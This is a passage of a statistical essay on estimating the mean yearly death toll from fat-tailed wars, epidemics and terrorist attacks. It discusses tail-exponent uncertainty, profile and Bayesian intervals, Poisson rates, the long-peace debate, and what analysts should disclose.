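When alpha is uncertain, convexity makes the possible errors in the estimated mean larger on the upper side but not more probable. If alpha is equally likely to lie above or below its fitted value, the true mean is equally likely to lie below or above the estimate, because each alpha corresponds to one mean. Jensen's inequality therefore does not imply Taleb's wider conclusion that the true mean is more likely to be above the estimate than below it because unreliable historical data on violence make alpha uncertain.

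The inequality also assumes that the errors leave the average alpha unchanged. Exaggerated tolls for the largest wars would break this assumption and make the danger look greater than it is. In the example with a g of 1.07, correcting this bias lowers the war estimate by about 30 per cent, whereas uncertainty raises it by 6 per cent.

Most of the uncertainty about alpha comes from the small number of events rather than from inaccurate tolls. In the epidemic test, the 20 per cent errors in the tolls give xi a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with a standard error of 0.52 from having only 25 events. Those errors alone would raise the expected mean by about 3 per cent. The much larger corrections in the table come from the short record, and perfectly accurate tolls would hardly reduce them.

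The same convexity can justify a correction in the opposite direction. If the true alpha for wars were 0.63 and history could run again many times, the fitted alphas would scatter around 0.63, and the means calculated from them would be about 6 per cent too high on average. A statistician who wants an estimator that is right when averaged over such reruns would therefore adjust it downwards. Taleb's upward correction suits a planner who has only one fitted alpha, regards the true value as scattered around it, and wants the expected number of deaths. Neither is wrong, but a report that includes the correction should state which of these aims it serves.

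### Ranges that are not symmetric

A range of one standard error either way assumes that the errors are symmetric, which is doubtful for short records. Profile likelihood avoids this assumption. As *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) explains, the analyst fixes the tail exponent, finds the best-fitting value of the other parameter, and records the log-likelihood. After repeating this for many exponents, the analyst forms a 95 per cent interval from those whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

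For the 25 largest epidemics, this method gives a range for xi of about 0.85 to 3.0, while the standard error gives about 0.6 to 2.6. The new range extends almost twice as far above the estimate of 1.62 as below it. With the best sigma for each end of the range, the average epidemic above the threshold would kill about 9 million people at the low end and about 350 million at the high end. Wars have a much longer record, and the ordinary 95 per cent range for their xi, with sigma fixed, gives averages of about 15 to 54 million deaths.

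Both ranges include the sample means, 13.9 million for epidemics and 17.7 million for wars. The best estimates are well above these means, but sampling error alone leaves some doubt about whether the true averages are too.

Simulations support using profile likelihood for short records. *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions* (Bolívar, Díaz-Francés and Ortega, 2010) tested it on samples of 25 to 100 block maxima, each the largest value in a period such as a year. Ordinary intervals missed the true quantile too often and tended to be too low, while the profile intervals performed adequately. *Empirical Likelihood based Confidence Regions for first order parameters of heavy-tailed distributions* (Worms and Worms, 2010) used a related method to build joint regions for xi and sigma. These also performed better than regions based on standard errors.

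Bayesian methods assign a probability to every pair of xi and sigma. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. Averaging the shadow mean over the posterior automatically includes Taleb's correction and accounts for the link between xi and sigma. Without the upper bound, any posterior probability that xi is 1 or more would make the expected toll infinite.

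*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) uses this kind of averaging to forecast future extremes, with a version of the generalized Pareto distribution for counts such as deaths. In simulations with samples of 50, *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (2025) found that maximum likelihood underestimated extreme quantiles, so later events exceeded them too often, while the Bayesian estimates were exceeded as often as intended. For power-law tails, *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025) found that Bayesian intervals contained the true tail index more reliably than ordinary intervals in small and moderate samples, but ordinary intervals did better for the scale.

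With very few events, the prior can matter as much as the data. In simulations for *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026), the posterior for the generalized Pareto shape with 100 observations was wide, skewed to the right and still partly reflected the prior. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time, but this problem disappeared with 500 observations. With only 25 events in the tail, a Bayesian estimate of the average for epidemics is worth reporting only alongside its prior, and preferably with the results under at least one other prior.

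## From the size of events to a yearly risk

Under the fitted tail, the average large war kills about 30.5 million people, but a planner also needs to know how often such wars happen. The expected yearly toll is the average number of events per year, lambda, multiplied by their average size:

expected yearly toll = lambda × mean of Y.

The formula holds if the sizes of events don't depend on how many occur in a year. Using it to forecast also means assuming that the rate and the distribution of sizes will stay the same.

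The record has about 330 wars with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths in 2,015 years, or one every six years. Multiplying this rate by a mean of 30.5 million deaths per war gives about 5 million deaths a year, or 0.07 per cent of humanity. Using the sample mean of 17.7 million instead gives 2.9 million a year.

A typical year would have fewer deaths than the average of 5 million. Under the fit, two thirds of that average comes from wars that would kill more than a billion people, which happen about once in 1,000 years. Over a century the expected toll is about 500 million, with a standard deviation of 1.3 billion, but most centuries would have far fewer deaths than the average.

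The rate and the mean have to come from the same period. The record has only 61 wars from before 1500, so at least 269 of the 330 large wars took place after that, or one every 1.9 years. With Cirillo and Taleb's xi for wars since 1500 (1.47) and the same sigma, the average large war kills about 22 million people, and the expected toll is at least 11 million a year. That is more than twice the figure for the whole record, a bigger difference than the factor of 1.6 between the three ways of ending the tail. Multiplying the post-1500 rate by the whole-record mean of 30.5 million would give 16 million deaths a year, but this assumes the missing early wars were as deadly as the recorded ones, and most were probably small.

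### Events at a constant rate

A Poisson process is the simplest model of events that occur at random times. The chance of an event in a short period is proportional to the length of the period, and events in one period do not affect the chance of events in another. With a rate of lambda per year, the chance of exactly n events in t years is

(lambda × t)^n × e^(−lambda × t) / n!

The chance of no events is therefore e^(−lambda × t), and the gaps between events have an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/lambda. The expected wait for the next event is the same however long ago the last one happened, so a war does not become more likely after a long peace. A process with a constant lambda is called homogeneous.

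If each event independently has a chance p of exceeding some level, the events above that level form a Poisson process with rate lambda × p. In the war fit, 2.7 per cent of large wars kill more than 100 million people. At the rate for the whole record, this means one such war every 230 years on average and a 35 per cent chance of at least one in a century.

Published probabilities are easy to misread without this step. Cirillo and Taleb's chapter for a Nobel symposium gives a 1 per cent probability of a conflict with at least 26.8 million victims, before rescaling. This probability is per conflict, not per year. It implies one such war every 360 years at the whole record's rate of 0.28 conflicts a year, or one every 100 years at the rate since 1500.

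### The gaps between large wars

Cirillo and Taleb found that wars with more than 5 million recorded deaths began 93 years apart on average. They conclude that sixty years without such a war is far too short a time to show that the danger has fallen.

If the mean gap is 93 years, the probability of a gap of at least 70 years is e^(−70/93), or 47 per cent. For a gap of at least 81 years, the time from 1945 to 2026, the probability is 42 per cent. It falls below 5 per cent only for gaps longer than about 279 years.

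The result depends on how one measures size. A comment in the online discussion *No peace in our time?* points out that the gaps between wars are much shorter when tolls are rescaled, which makes the quiet since 1945 look less ordinary. In the revised war paper, wars with more than 10 million rescaled deaths are 52 years apart on average, so a 70-year gap has a probability of 26 per cent, which is still unremarkable.

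Cirillo and Taleb tested for a constant rate using only the period since 1500, where the record is more complete. The gaps between large wars roughly follow an exponential distribution, and the length of one gap does not help predict the next. They also divided the period into equal parts and could not reject the hypothesis that a war was equally likely to fall in each part.

That last result cannot hold for all 504 wars since 1500, although the paper mentions this number when describing the test. Cirillo and Taleb's symposium chapter notes that the number of conflicts per 20 years is "clearly increasing". In a separate note, Taleb counts about 206 since the Second World War, but a constant rate would put only about 68 of the 504 in those seven decades. Fuller records of recent conflicts could explain the rise for small wars, and a constant rate is more believable for large ones.

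The spread of the gaps provides another check. For an exponential distribution, the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the gaps from their mean, equals 2/e (about 0.74) times the mean. The next table divides the published deviations by the published means.

| Deaths above | Mean gap, recorded tolls | Deviation / mean | Mean gap, rescaled tolls | Deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
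| 500,000 | 24 years | 1.48 | 10 years | 1.65 |
| 1 million | 34 years | 1.40 | 13 years | 1.55 |
| 5 million | 93 years | 1.22 | 35 years | 1.34 |
| 10 million | 133 years | 1.03 | 52 years | 1.22 |
| 50 million | 346 years | 0.94 | 104 years | 1.10 |

Every ratio is above 0.74. Wars with more than 5 million recorded deaths have only about 20 gaps between them, but the standard error of their ratio is about 0.11, so chance is unlikely to explain the value of 1.22. Over the whole record, the gaps vary too much for a constant rate.

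Either large wars really cluster in time, or the gaps in the early centuries are too long because historians missed some wars. Historians are less likely to miss the largest wars, so the fall in the ratio as the threshold rises suggests that missing wars are at least part of the explanation. If so, the true mean gap is shorter than 93 years and the recent quiet is more unusual than it seems. With a mean gap of 50 years, for example, the probability of 70 years without such a war would be 25 per cent.

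### The dispute over the long peace

People were claiming that war was dying out decades before the two world wars. Cirillo and Taleb quote the historian H. T. Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was "steadily declining" and pointed to the nearly forty years of peace before the hostilities of his own time.

The modern dispute is about the period since 1945, which John Gaddis called the "long peace". Pinker popularized the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to an early criticism by Taleb, Pinker says the term refers to a specific fact about the past, the near disappearance of wars between great powers and between developed states. He denies having claimed that major wars are now impossible or that the mean of war deaths has changed.

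Pinker argues that this is more than luck, pointing out that states have almost stopped conquering territory, that conscription and military spending relative to GDP have fallen, and that developed states no longer plan wars against one another. These observations are relevant to the rate of future wars, but they are hard to quantify, and a test that uses only dates and death tolls cannot take them into account.

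Cirillo and Taleb object that it is incoherent to say violence has fallen when the risk of an extreme war may not have fallen, because extreme wars largely determine the mean. Pinker replies that wars can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive, and that whether the world is then "safer" overall is a matter of semantics.

The formula for the expected toll implies that ending every large war with fewer than 10 million rescaled deaths would remove 88 per cent of large wars but reduce the expected yearly toll by just 4 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb are therefore right that a decline in ordinary wars is weak evidence that expected deaths have fallen. But Pinker's main claim concerns great-power wars, which include the two world wars, and a lasting fall in their frequency could reduce the expected toll substantially.

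### A test that could not detect peace

Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, tested whether the drop in war deaths since 1945 could be chance. He fitted a straight line through the death tolls of roughly 206 conflicts, starting with the Second World War at 227 million rescaled deaths. The line falls by about 156,000 deaths per conflict. He then simulated 100,000 sequences that began with the same war and continued with random draws from a fixed power law. Their slopes averaged −28,000, with a standard deviation of 404,000, so the real slope is only about 0.3 standard deviations from the average for an unchanging process.

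This shows that the drop is compatible with no change, but the test could hardly have given any other result. If every conflict after the Second World War had killed no one, the first point would still be 227 million, the rest would be zero, and the fitted line would fall by about 32,000 deaths per conflict. That slope is less than 0.01 standard deviations from the simulated average. The test therefore cannot distinguish complete peace from an unchanged risk of war, so it provides no evidence against a decline.

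In the symposium chapter, Cirillo and Taleb first write that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change ("we cannot say"), but later answer "no" to the question of whether there is any trend. Their evidence supports only the first conclusion.

### Clauset's simulated histories

The most detailed case for a constant risk comes from Clauset's analysis of 95 interstate wars, which began 1.91 years apart on average. Clauset defines a large war as one in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars occurred between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

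Clauset simulated histories in which nothing changes. Each simulation kept the real starting dates and gave every war a size drawn at random from the record. Of these histories, 62 per cent had a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Only 11 per cent had ten or more large wars within 27 years, as happened between 1914 and 1939. If the risk is constant, the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43 per cent over 100 years.

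Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimates that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a trend. Clauset extended the post-war pattern into the future until 95 per cent of the simulated histories had accumulated more large wars than this extended record. The totals start in 1823, so the violence before 1940 offsets part of the quiet after it, and the test is slow to detect a change. Clauset told Nautilus that the wait might be shorter with a model that included where wars took place, who fought them and why.

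The figure of 62 per cent is the chance of a long quiet period anywhere in the 181 years, whereas the long peace refers to the years since the Second World War. If each of the 24 large wars was equally likely to fall in any year, the chance that five or fewer would fall between 1940 and 2003 is about 10 per cent. This lower figure is appropriate if there was a reason to expect a change at that point, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons, but it is too low if the date was chosen after seeing the data.

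Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the margin is small. Clauset's data leave out the war in Ukraine, which has passed the threshold for a large war. If it is the only large interstate war since 2003, extending the count to 2026 lowers the 10 per cent figure to about 4 per cent. If there has been a second, the figure falls only to about 8 per cent.

### No detected trend is not the same as no trend

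A significance test assumes that nothing has changed and rejects that assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. When events are rare, even a large change may not produce such data. If the rate of large interstate wars had halved after 1939, the simple test above, with 24 large wars in total, would detect the change at the 5 per cent level only about 39 per cent of the time.

A confidence interval describes the evidence better than a verdict of "no trend". Clauset's counts suggest that the rate fell by about half, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 86 per cent to a rise of 33 per cent. These counts alone do not support Clauset's conclusion that any change "cannot have been a dramatic shift", because the interval includes very large falls.

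The counts are also some evidence that the rate fell, even though the difference is not statistically significant. A split with five of the 24 large wars in the later period is about 3.3 times as probable if the rate halved as if it stayed the same. If the two possibilities had even odds beforehand, the chance of a halving is now about 77 per cent. A lower initial chance would give a lower figure, and choosing 1939 as the dividing line after seeing the data makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

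Clauset gives two reasons why the world total might look constant even if the causes of war have changed. Fewer wars in Europe may have coincided with more in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, or changes in other kinds of conflict may have offset each other. In either case, a constant total could be a coincidence and might not last.

### Searching for the moment of change

Other researchers have looked for a change in the size of wars instead of their frequency. In a University of Oslo blog post, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort used Clauset's data and the same threshold of 7,061 battle deaths. He tried every possible date for a change in the tail exponent and found the clearest break in February 1965, during the Vietnam War.

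Alpha, converted from the density exponents, is 0.45 for the 37 wars before the break and 0.93 for the 14 after it. About one in nine wars above the threshold would exceed a million battle deaths with the earlier exponent, compared with one in 100 with the later one.

Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, but this calculation treats 1965 as chosen in advance. Picking the best of many dates makes a striking difference more likely to appear by chance. A general test for change at any date was not significant, and a version designed to detect this kind of break had a p-value of 0.06. Hjort also found that a constant rate describes the gaps between interstate wars well, although a rate that varies over time fits slightly better.

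Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, extended the analysis using 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. They modelled all the wars, not only the largest, with a three-parameter curve whose upper end is a power law. Their best estimate for the date of the change is 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Hjort told the university's magazine, Apollon, that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War, but that the number of deaths clearly differed before and after the change.

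Some methods allow for several changes. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994. Different methods agree on a change around 1950, which is stronger evidence than any single p-value, but they are not independent because they use much the same wars. Four changes in two centuries would also make it risky to assume that the current level will last.

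A short record can also be supplemented with other data. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) pairs the battle deaths with the yearly frequency of the word "anti-war" in millions of digitised books. The model treats shifts in the use of the word and in the size of wars as signs of the same underlying change. This could narrow the range of possible dates for that change, but only if the assumption is right. It might not hold, because people may write more about opposing war in response to a war that is going on.

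### Civil wars and escalation

These tests cover only wars between states. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, report 38 interstate wars since 1946, averaging 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, averaging 20,858. These figures imply that civil wars account for about 53 per cent of the battle deaths, so a fall in wars between states does not by itself show that war in general has declined.

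They also examined how wars become large, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. From one year to the next, deaths were about as likely to rise by a factor of 10 or even 100 as to fall by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states carried a continuing risk of escalation. A simple model built from these yearly changes reproduces the sizes of interstate wars over the past 200 years, but only after the intensity of fighting is increased.

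Escalation affects the yearly risk because a war's size is not settled when it begins. The rate multiplied by the mean gives the expected deaths from wars that have yet to start, but a forecast for the coming year also has to include the wars already under way, any of which could grow. Clauset, Walter and colleagues found that escalation made the final size of ongoing civil wars very hard to predict. They also describe claims of a lasting trend towards fewer or smaller wars as still controversial.

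### A changing rate of epidemics

The epidemic list has 25 outbreaks with at least 200,000 deaths in about 2,450 years, or one every 98 years. Multiplying this rate by the recalculated average of 57 million deaths per outbreak gives about 580,000 deaths a year. This assumes a constant rate, which is much harder to defend for epidemics than for wars.

Six outbreaks on the list killed at least 14.9 million people, the death toll used here for COVID-19. Only two of them, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, came before 1850. The other four are the third plague pandemic, the Spanish flu, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. If the rate had been constant since 429 BC, the chance of four or more of the six falling after 1850 would be about 1 in 3,000. Choosing 1850 after seeing the list exaggerates the contrast, but chance alone is still a poor explanation.

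Population growth is a better explanation, since an outbreak can kill far more people in a world of billions than in one of 200 million. The pattern reverses when outbreaks are measured by the share of humanity killed. The Antonine plague, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death each killed a larger share than any outbreak since 1850. Severe epidemics can therefore appear to have become more or less common in the same list, depending on the unit.

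Counts of smaller outbreaks have risen in many low- and middle-income countries, according to *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality*, which covers 1,185 epidemics between 1990 and 2019, about 40 a year. Better reporting could explain part of the increase. Even a real increase in small outbreaks would not raise the expected toll much unless large ones also became more common.

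An analyst can allow for such changes by letting lambda vary over time. The expected number of events in a period is then the area under lambda over that period, and the chance of at least one event above a level y is

1 − e^(−p × area),

where p is the chance that an event exceeds y. Marani and co-authors (2021) let the rate of epidemics vary in this way and report yearly probabilities.

The choice of rate can matter more than any detail of the tail. At the average rate since 429 BC, an outbreak with at least 14.9 million deaths happens about once every 408 years, so the chance of one in the next ten years is 2.4 per cent. At the rate from 1850 to 2020, it happens about once every 43 years, and the chance is 21 per cent. The recent rate is the better guide to deaths in a world of today's size, but it comes from only four events. The 95 per cent range for a Poisson rate based on four events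 runs from about a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times it, which gives a ten-year chance of 6 to 45 per cent.

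## Which figures to report when the average is not pinned down

An analyst can describe a fitted tail by its mean, by a quantile (the toll that a given share of events exceeds), or by the chance that an event exceeds a given toll. Some of these figures are much more stable than others. The table below compares six of them, calculated from the fit for wars with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths.

The central estimates use the log transformation and a bound of 7.2 billion. The third column shows how much each figure varies across the three tail endings if the largest possible war kills between 20 and 100 per cent of humanity. The last column shows the effect of changing xi by one standard error with sigma fixed.

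| Figure | Central estimate | Range across bounds and endings | Range across xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toll | 30.5 million | 11.5 to 34.4 million | 22 to 42 million |
| Average toll of the worst tenth | 292 million | 100 to 330 million | 200 to 400 million |
| Toll that 1 war in 10 exceeds | 12.0 million | 11.2 to 12.0 million | 9.7 to 15.0 million |
| Toll that 1 war in 100 exceeds | 460 million | 250 to 475 million | 280 to 750 million |
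| Chance of over 100 million deaths | 2.65% | 2.2 to 2.7% | 2.0 to 3.3% |
| Chance of over 1 billion deaths | 0.60% | 0.13 to 0.63% | 0.41 to 0.84% |

The chance of more than 100 million deaths hardly depends on the bound, because the record includes several wars of that size. Only one recorded war passed 1 billion, and the chance of another varies almost fivefold with the bound and the ending.

The 1-in-100 quantile is more sensitive to xi than the mean is, even though about three of the 330 wars should lie beyond it. With an alpha of 0.63, doubling a toll lowers the chance of exceeding it by only about a third, so halving that chance takes a toll about three times as large. A modest error in a probability therefore becomes a large error in a quantile. It is safer to choose a toll and estimate the probability of exceeding it than to choose a probability and estimate the toll. The same caution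 applies to median shortfall, which is itself a quantile.

A single mean does not show how much it depends on the bound. Corral concludes that the available data cannot establish the mean under any model, but a range of means, each reported with its bound and the way the tail ends, at least gives the order of magnitude. The mean is easier to defend when the plausible values of xi all lie well below 1. In *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, the credible interval for the tail shape of disaster deaths lies entirely below 1, so the expected toll is finite even without a bound.

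Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, object to reporting the probability that an event exceeds a given size, which they call "essentially useless for risk management purposes". The probability of exceeding 100 million deaths, for example, treats 101 million deaths and 7 billion deaths alike. They point out that insurers use expected shortfall instead. But expected shortfall depends on the bound as much as the mean does, as the worst tenth in the table shows. Reporting the probabilities of exceeding several sizes conveys severity and shows where the estimates stop being reliable.

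These probabilities are per war, and converting them to probabilities over a period adds the uncertainty in the rate of wars. The chance that a century includes a war with more than 100 million rescaled deaths is 35 per cent based on the whole record, but at least 66 per cent with the rate and xi for wars since 1500.

### The chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) is a good example of how to report a rare catastrophe. It uses a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, compiled by RAND and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest. Clauset and Woodard estimated the probability of at least one attack the size of September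 11 over those 40 years.

They set the 2001 attack aside, so that it could not influence the fit, and repeated three steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw a new record of the same length from the remaining attacks, with replacement.
2. Fit a tail to the attacks above a threshold, which is either fixed at 10 deaths or estimated again each time.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more.

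The average of these chances is the estimate, and their spread gives a 90 per cent interval.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, and their tail has an alpha of 1.4. The chance that a given attack reaches 2,749 deaths is (10/2,749)^1.4, or 0.000385. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32 per cent.

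| Tail | Threshold | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20 to 41% |
| Power law | estimated | 35% | 18 to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12 to 27% |
| Lognormal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6 to 17% |

A stretched exponential tail eventually thins faster than any power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential. The data could not rule out any of the three shapes, so Clauset and Woodard reported results for all of them. They did not average the models because an average can hide uncertainty about the tail and make the interval misleadingly narrow. All four estimates are well above 1 per cent, the cut-off they used for a statistical outlier.

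Clauset and Woodard also chose a question they could partly answer from the data. Their estimate extrapolates from about 500 deaths to 2,749 and needs neither an upper bound nor a mean.

Clauset and Woodard's headline range of 11 to 35 per cent is still too narrow to summarise the uncertainty, because it covers only the central estimates. The four intervals together run from 6 to 67 per cent. When they fitted a power law to the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, they got 53 per cent, with an interval of 12 to 85 per cent. A decision-maker who saw only the headline range would not know that the choice of database could matter more than the choice of tail shape.

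For the decade from 2012 to 2021, they calculated the chance under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks. Depending on the tail, it was 4 to 12 per cent at 400 attacks a year, 19 to 46 per cent at 2,000 (roughly the level of 2007, by their reckoning), and 64 to 94 per cent at 10,000.

A decade of data could hardly show which tail was right. At 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without an attack on the scale of 2001 would be only 1.5 times as likely under the lognormal as under the power law.

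### Where other statisticians disagreed

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed Clauset and Woodard's paper with six comments, under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Mohler (2013) observed that the forecasts varied more because of the unknown number of attacks than because of the choice of tail. In Mohler's own model, where the attack rate fluctuates, most of the probability lies between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks over the decade with at least 10 deaths each, a range that includes the roughly 1,650 implied by Clauset and Woodard's middle scenario.

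Reich and Porter (2013) replaced the simple power law with a generalized Pareto distribution and got much lower probabilities for 1968–2007.

| Threshold | Attacks above it | xi (90% interval) | Chance of at least one (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 8.9% (3.1 to 18.3%) |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.5) | 1% (0 to 7.1%) |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.25) | about 0% (0 to 0.2%) |

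Reich and Porter prefer a higher threshold because they doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to the one in 2001. They compare the attacks to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms reveal little about the tropical storms that cause most of the extremes. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard reply that flexible models risk overfitting when few events remain. They also give some priority to the power law because researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce it.

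The near-zero estimate is weak evidence because it comes from only 33 attacks and assigns almost no probability to an event that happened. But Reich and Porter found that sigma differs clearly from xi × L at all three thresholds, which counts against a simple power law. At the same threshold of 10 deaths, their more flexible tail gives an estimate less than a third as large as the power law's. Adding that estimate to Clauset and Woodard's results would have widened the headline range noticeably.

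Mohler found a similar problem with attacks that used explosives. A single power law gives a 37 per cent chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September, but it fits the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks poorly. Letting the slope change at 80 deaths lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. Mohler also suggested asking experts whether the fitted tail is physically plausible. The main power law gives a 5 per cent chance that the worst attack in such a record kills more than about 12,000 people, a toll that is hard to imagine from an attack with knives or guns.

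The intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data for which the true probability was known. In four of their six set-ups, the 90 per cent intervals contained that probability about as often as they should, but in the other two they contained it only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

A correct probability can mislead if the period is badly chosen. White (2013) notes that a chance of 11 to 35 per cent over 40 years sounds ominous, while the equivalent daily chance, around 1 in 100,000, sounds negligible. A planner needs the probability over the period the decision covers, such as the life of a building or a budget. Schoenberg (2013) adds that people's reactions to a forecast of terrorism may make it more or less likely to come true.

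In more recent work, Clauset, Walter and colleagues report whole distributions. They simulated civil wars starting in 2025 in four countries. The most likely toll was around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria. But most of the simulated wars caused between 1,000 and 1 million deaths, a spread that a single most likely figure would not show.

### When the expected loss is infinite

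The choice of figure also depends on how a decision-maker values very large losses. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman describes how the outcome in the extreme tail depends on how fast probabilities fall relative to how fast damages rise. If event size has tail exponent alpha and harm is proportional to size raised to the power m, the expected harm is finite only when alpha exceeds m.

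Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more when people are poorer. With a relative risk aversion of 3, a common assumption, a disaster that cuts consumption to 1/x of its present level causes harm that grows with x². If x has an alpha of 1.5, its mean is finite but the expected harm is infinite. Weitzman's more general "dismal theorem" implies that the possibility of extreme climate damage can make the expected loss infinite, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

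Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about choosing distributions, but argues that the theorem holds only under special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus explains elsewhere that the infinite loss comes from combining a fat tail with unlimited exposure. Deaths do not meet the second condition, because they cannot exceed the world population.

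A limit makes the average finite, but the average can still depend heavily on where the limit is. In the consumption example, suppose x follows a Pareto distribution starting at 1 and consumption can never fall below 1 per cent of its present level. Lowering this floor to 0.01 per cent makes the expected harm 11 times as large, although only one disaster in 1,000 would reach even the 1 per cent floor.

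The same problem affects war deaths if a government considers a war with 2 billion deaths more than twice as bad as one with 1 billion. For a bounded power law, the average of Y^p grows roughly in proportion to H^(p − alpha) when p is larger than alpha. If harm grows with the square of the toll, doubling the bound multiplies the expected harm by about 2.6, compared with 1.29 for the average toll. An analyst should therefore ask how the decision-maker weighs the worst outcomes before assuming that the choice of bound has little effect.

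### Acting without a precise forecast

A government can have good reason to act even if the mean is uncertain. In Weitzman's (2010) examples, the main reason to limit greenhouse gases is insurance against catastrophic warming. Cirillo and Taleb argue that precaution should be the "leading driver" of policy when a risk is both extreme and systemic, meaning it threatens a whole society at once.

Taleb and colleagues limit this argument to risks that multiply, such as infections that cause further infections. It doesn't cover car crashes, because one crash does not cause more across the country. For risks that multiply, they want precautions to begin before harm is proven and to stay in place until there is evidence of safety. This makes sense early in an outbreak, because cases can grow quickly during a delay. If they double every three days, waiting ten days for better data means facing an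 outbreak about ten times as large.

Precaution alone does not determine how much to spend or which risk to address first. On cost, Taleb and colleagues argue that early prevention is much cheaper than a late response, and that an uncontrolled epidemic damages the economy anyway. They recommend preventing super-spreading events, monitoring and quarantining long-distance travellers, and using cheap measures such as masks. They accept temporary lockdowns when earlier precautions have failed.

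Their case is convincing for cheap measures, but judging that a measure is cheap for its benefit already requires comparing costs with benefits. They give no rule for expensive measures, or for dividing a fixed budget between several precautions.

Even a rough estimate of the mean can help a government decide whether to fund a programme. The 95 per cent range for xi gave averages of about 9 to 350 million deaths per large epidemic, or 92,000 to 3.6 million a year at the historical rate. A programme that reduced this toll by 1 per cent would save between about 900 and 36,000 lives a year on average. If saving 900 lives a year is enough to justify the programme's cost, the government can go ahead without a more precise estimate. If the programme would need to save 10,000 a year, the decision depends on the tail, and the analyst should report that it does.

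### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes an average for rare catastrophes should state:

- the data, including which events and deaths count, whether the tolls are rescaled, and which period supplies the yearly rate;
- the threshold, the number of events above it, and the results at other reasonable thresholds;
- the upper bound, the reason for choosing it, and the result with a lower one;
- the shape of the tail, including the range for xi, how the tail ends, and the result under a rival such as the lognormal;
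- the share of the mean that comes from events larger than any on record, which is 63 per cent for the war estimate and about 88 per cent for the epidemic estimate.
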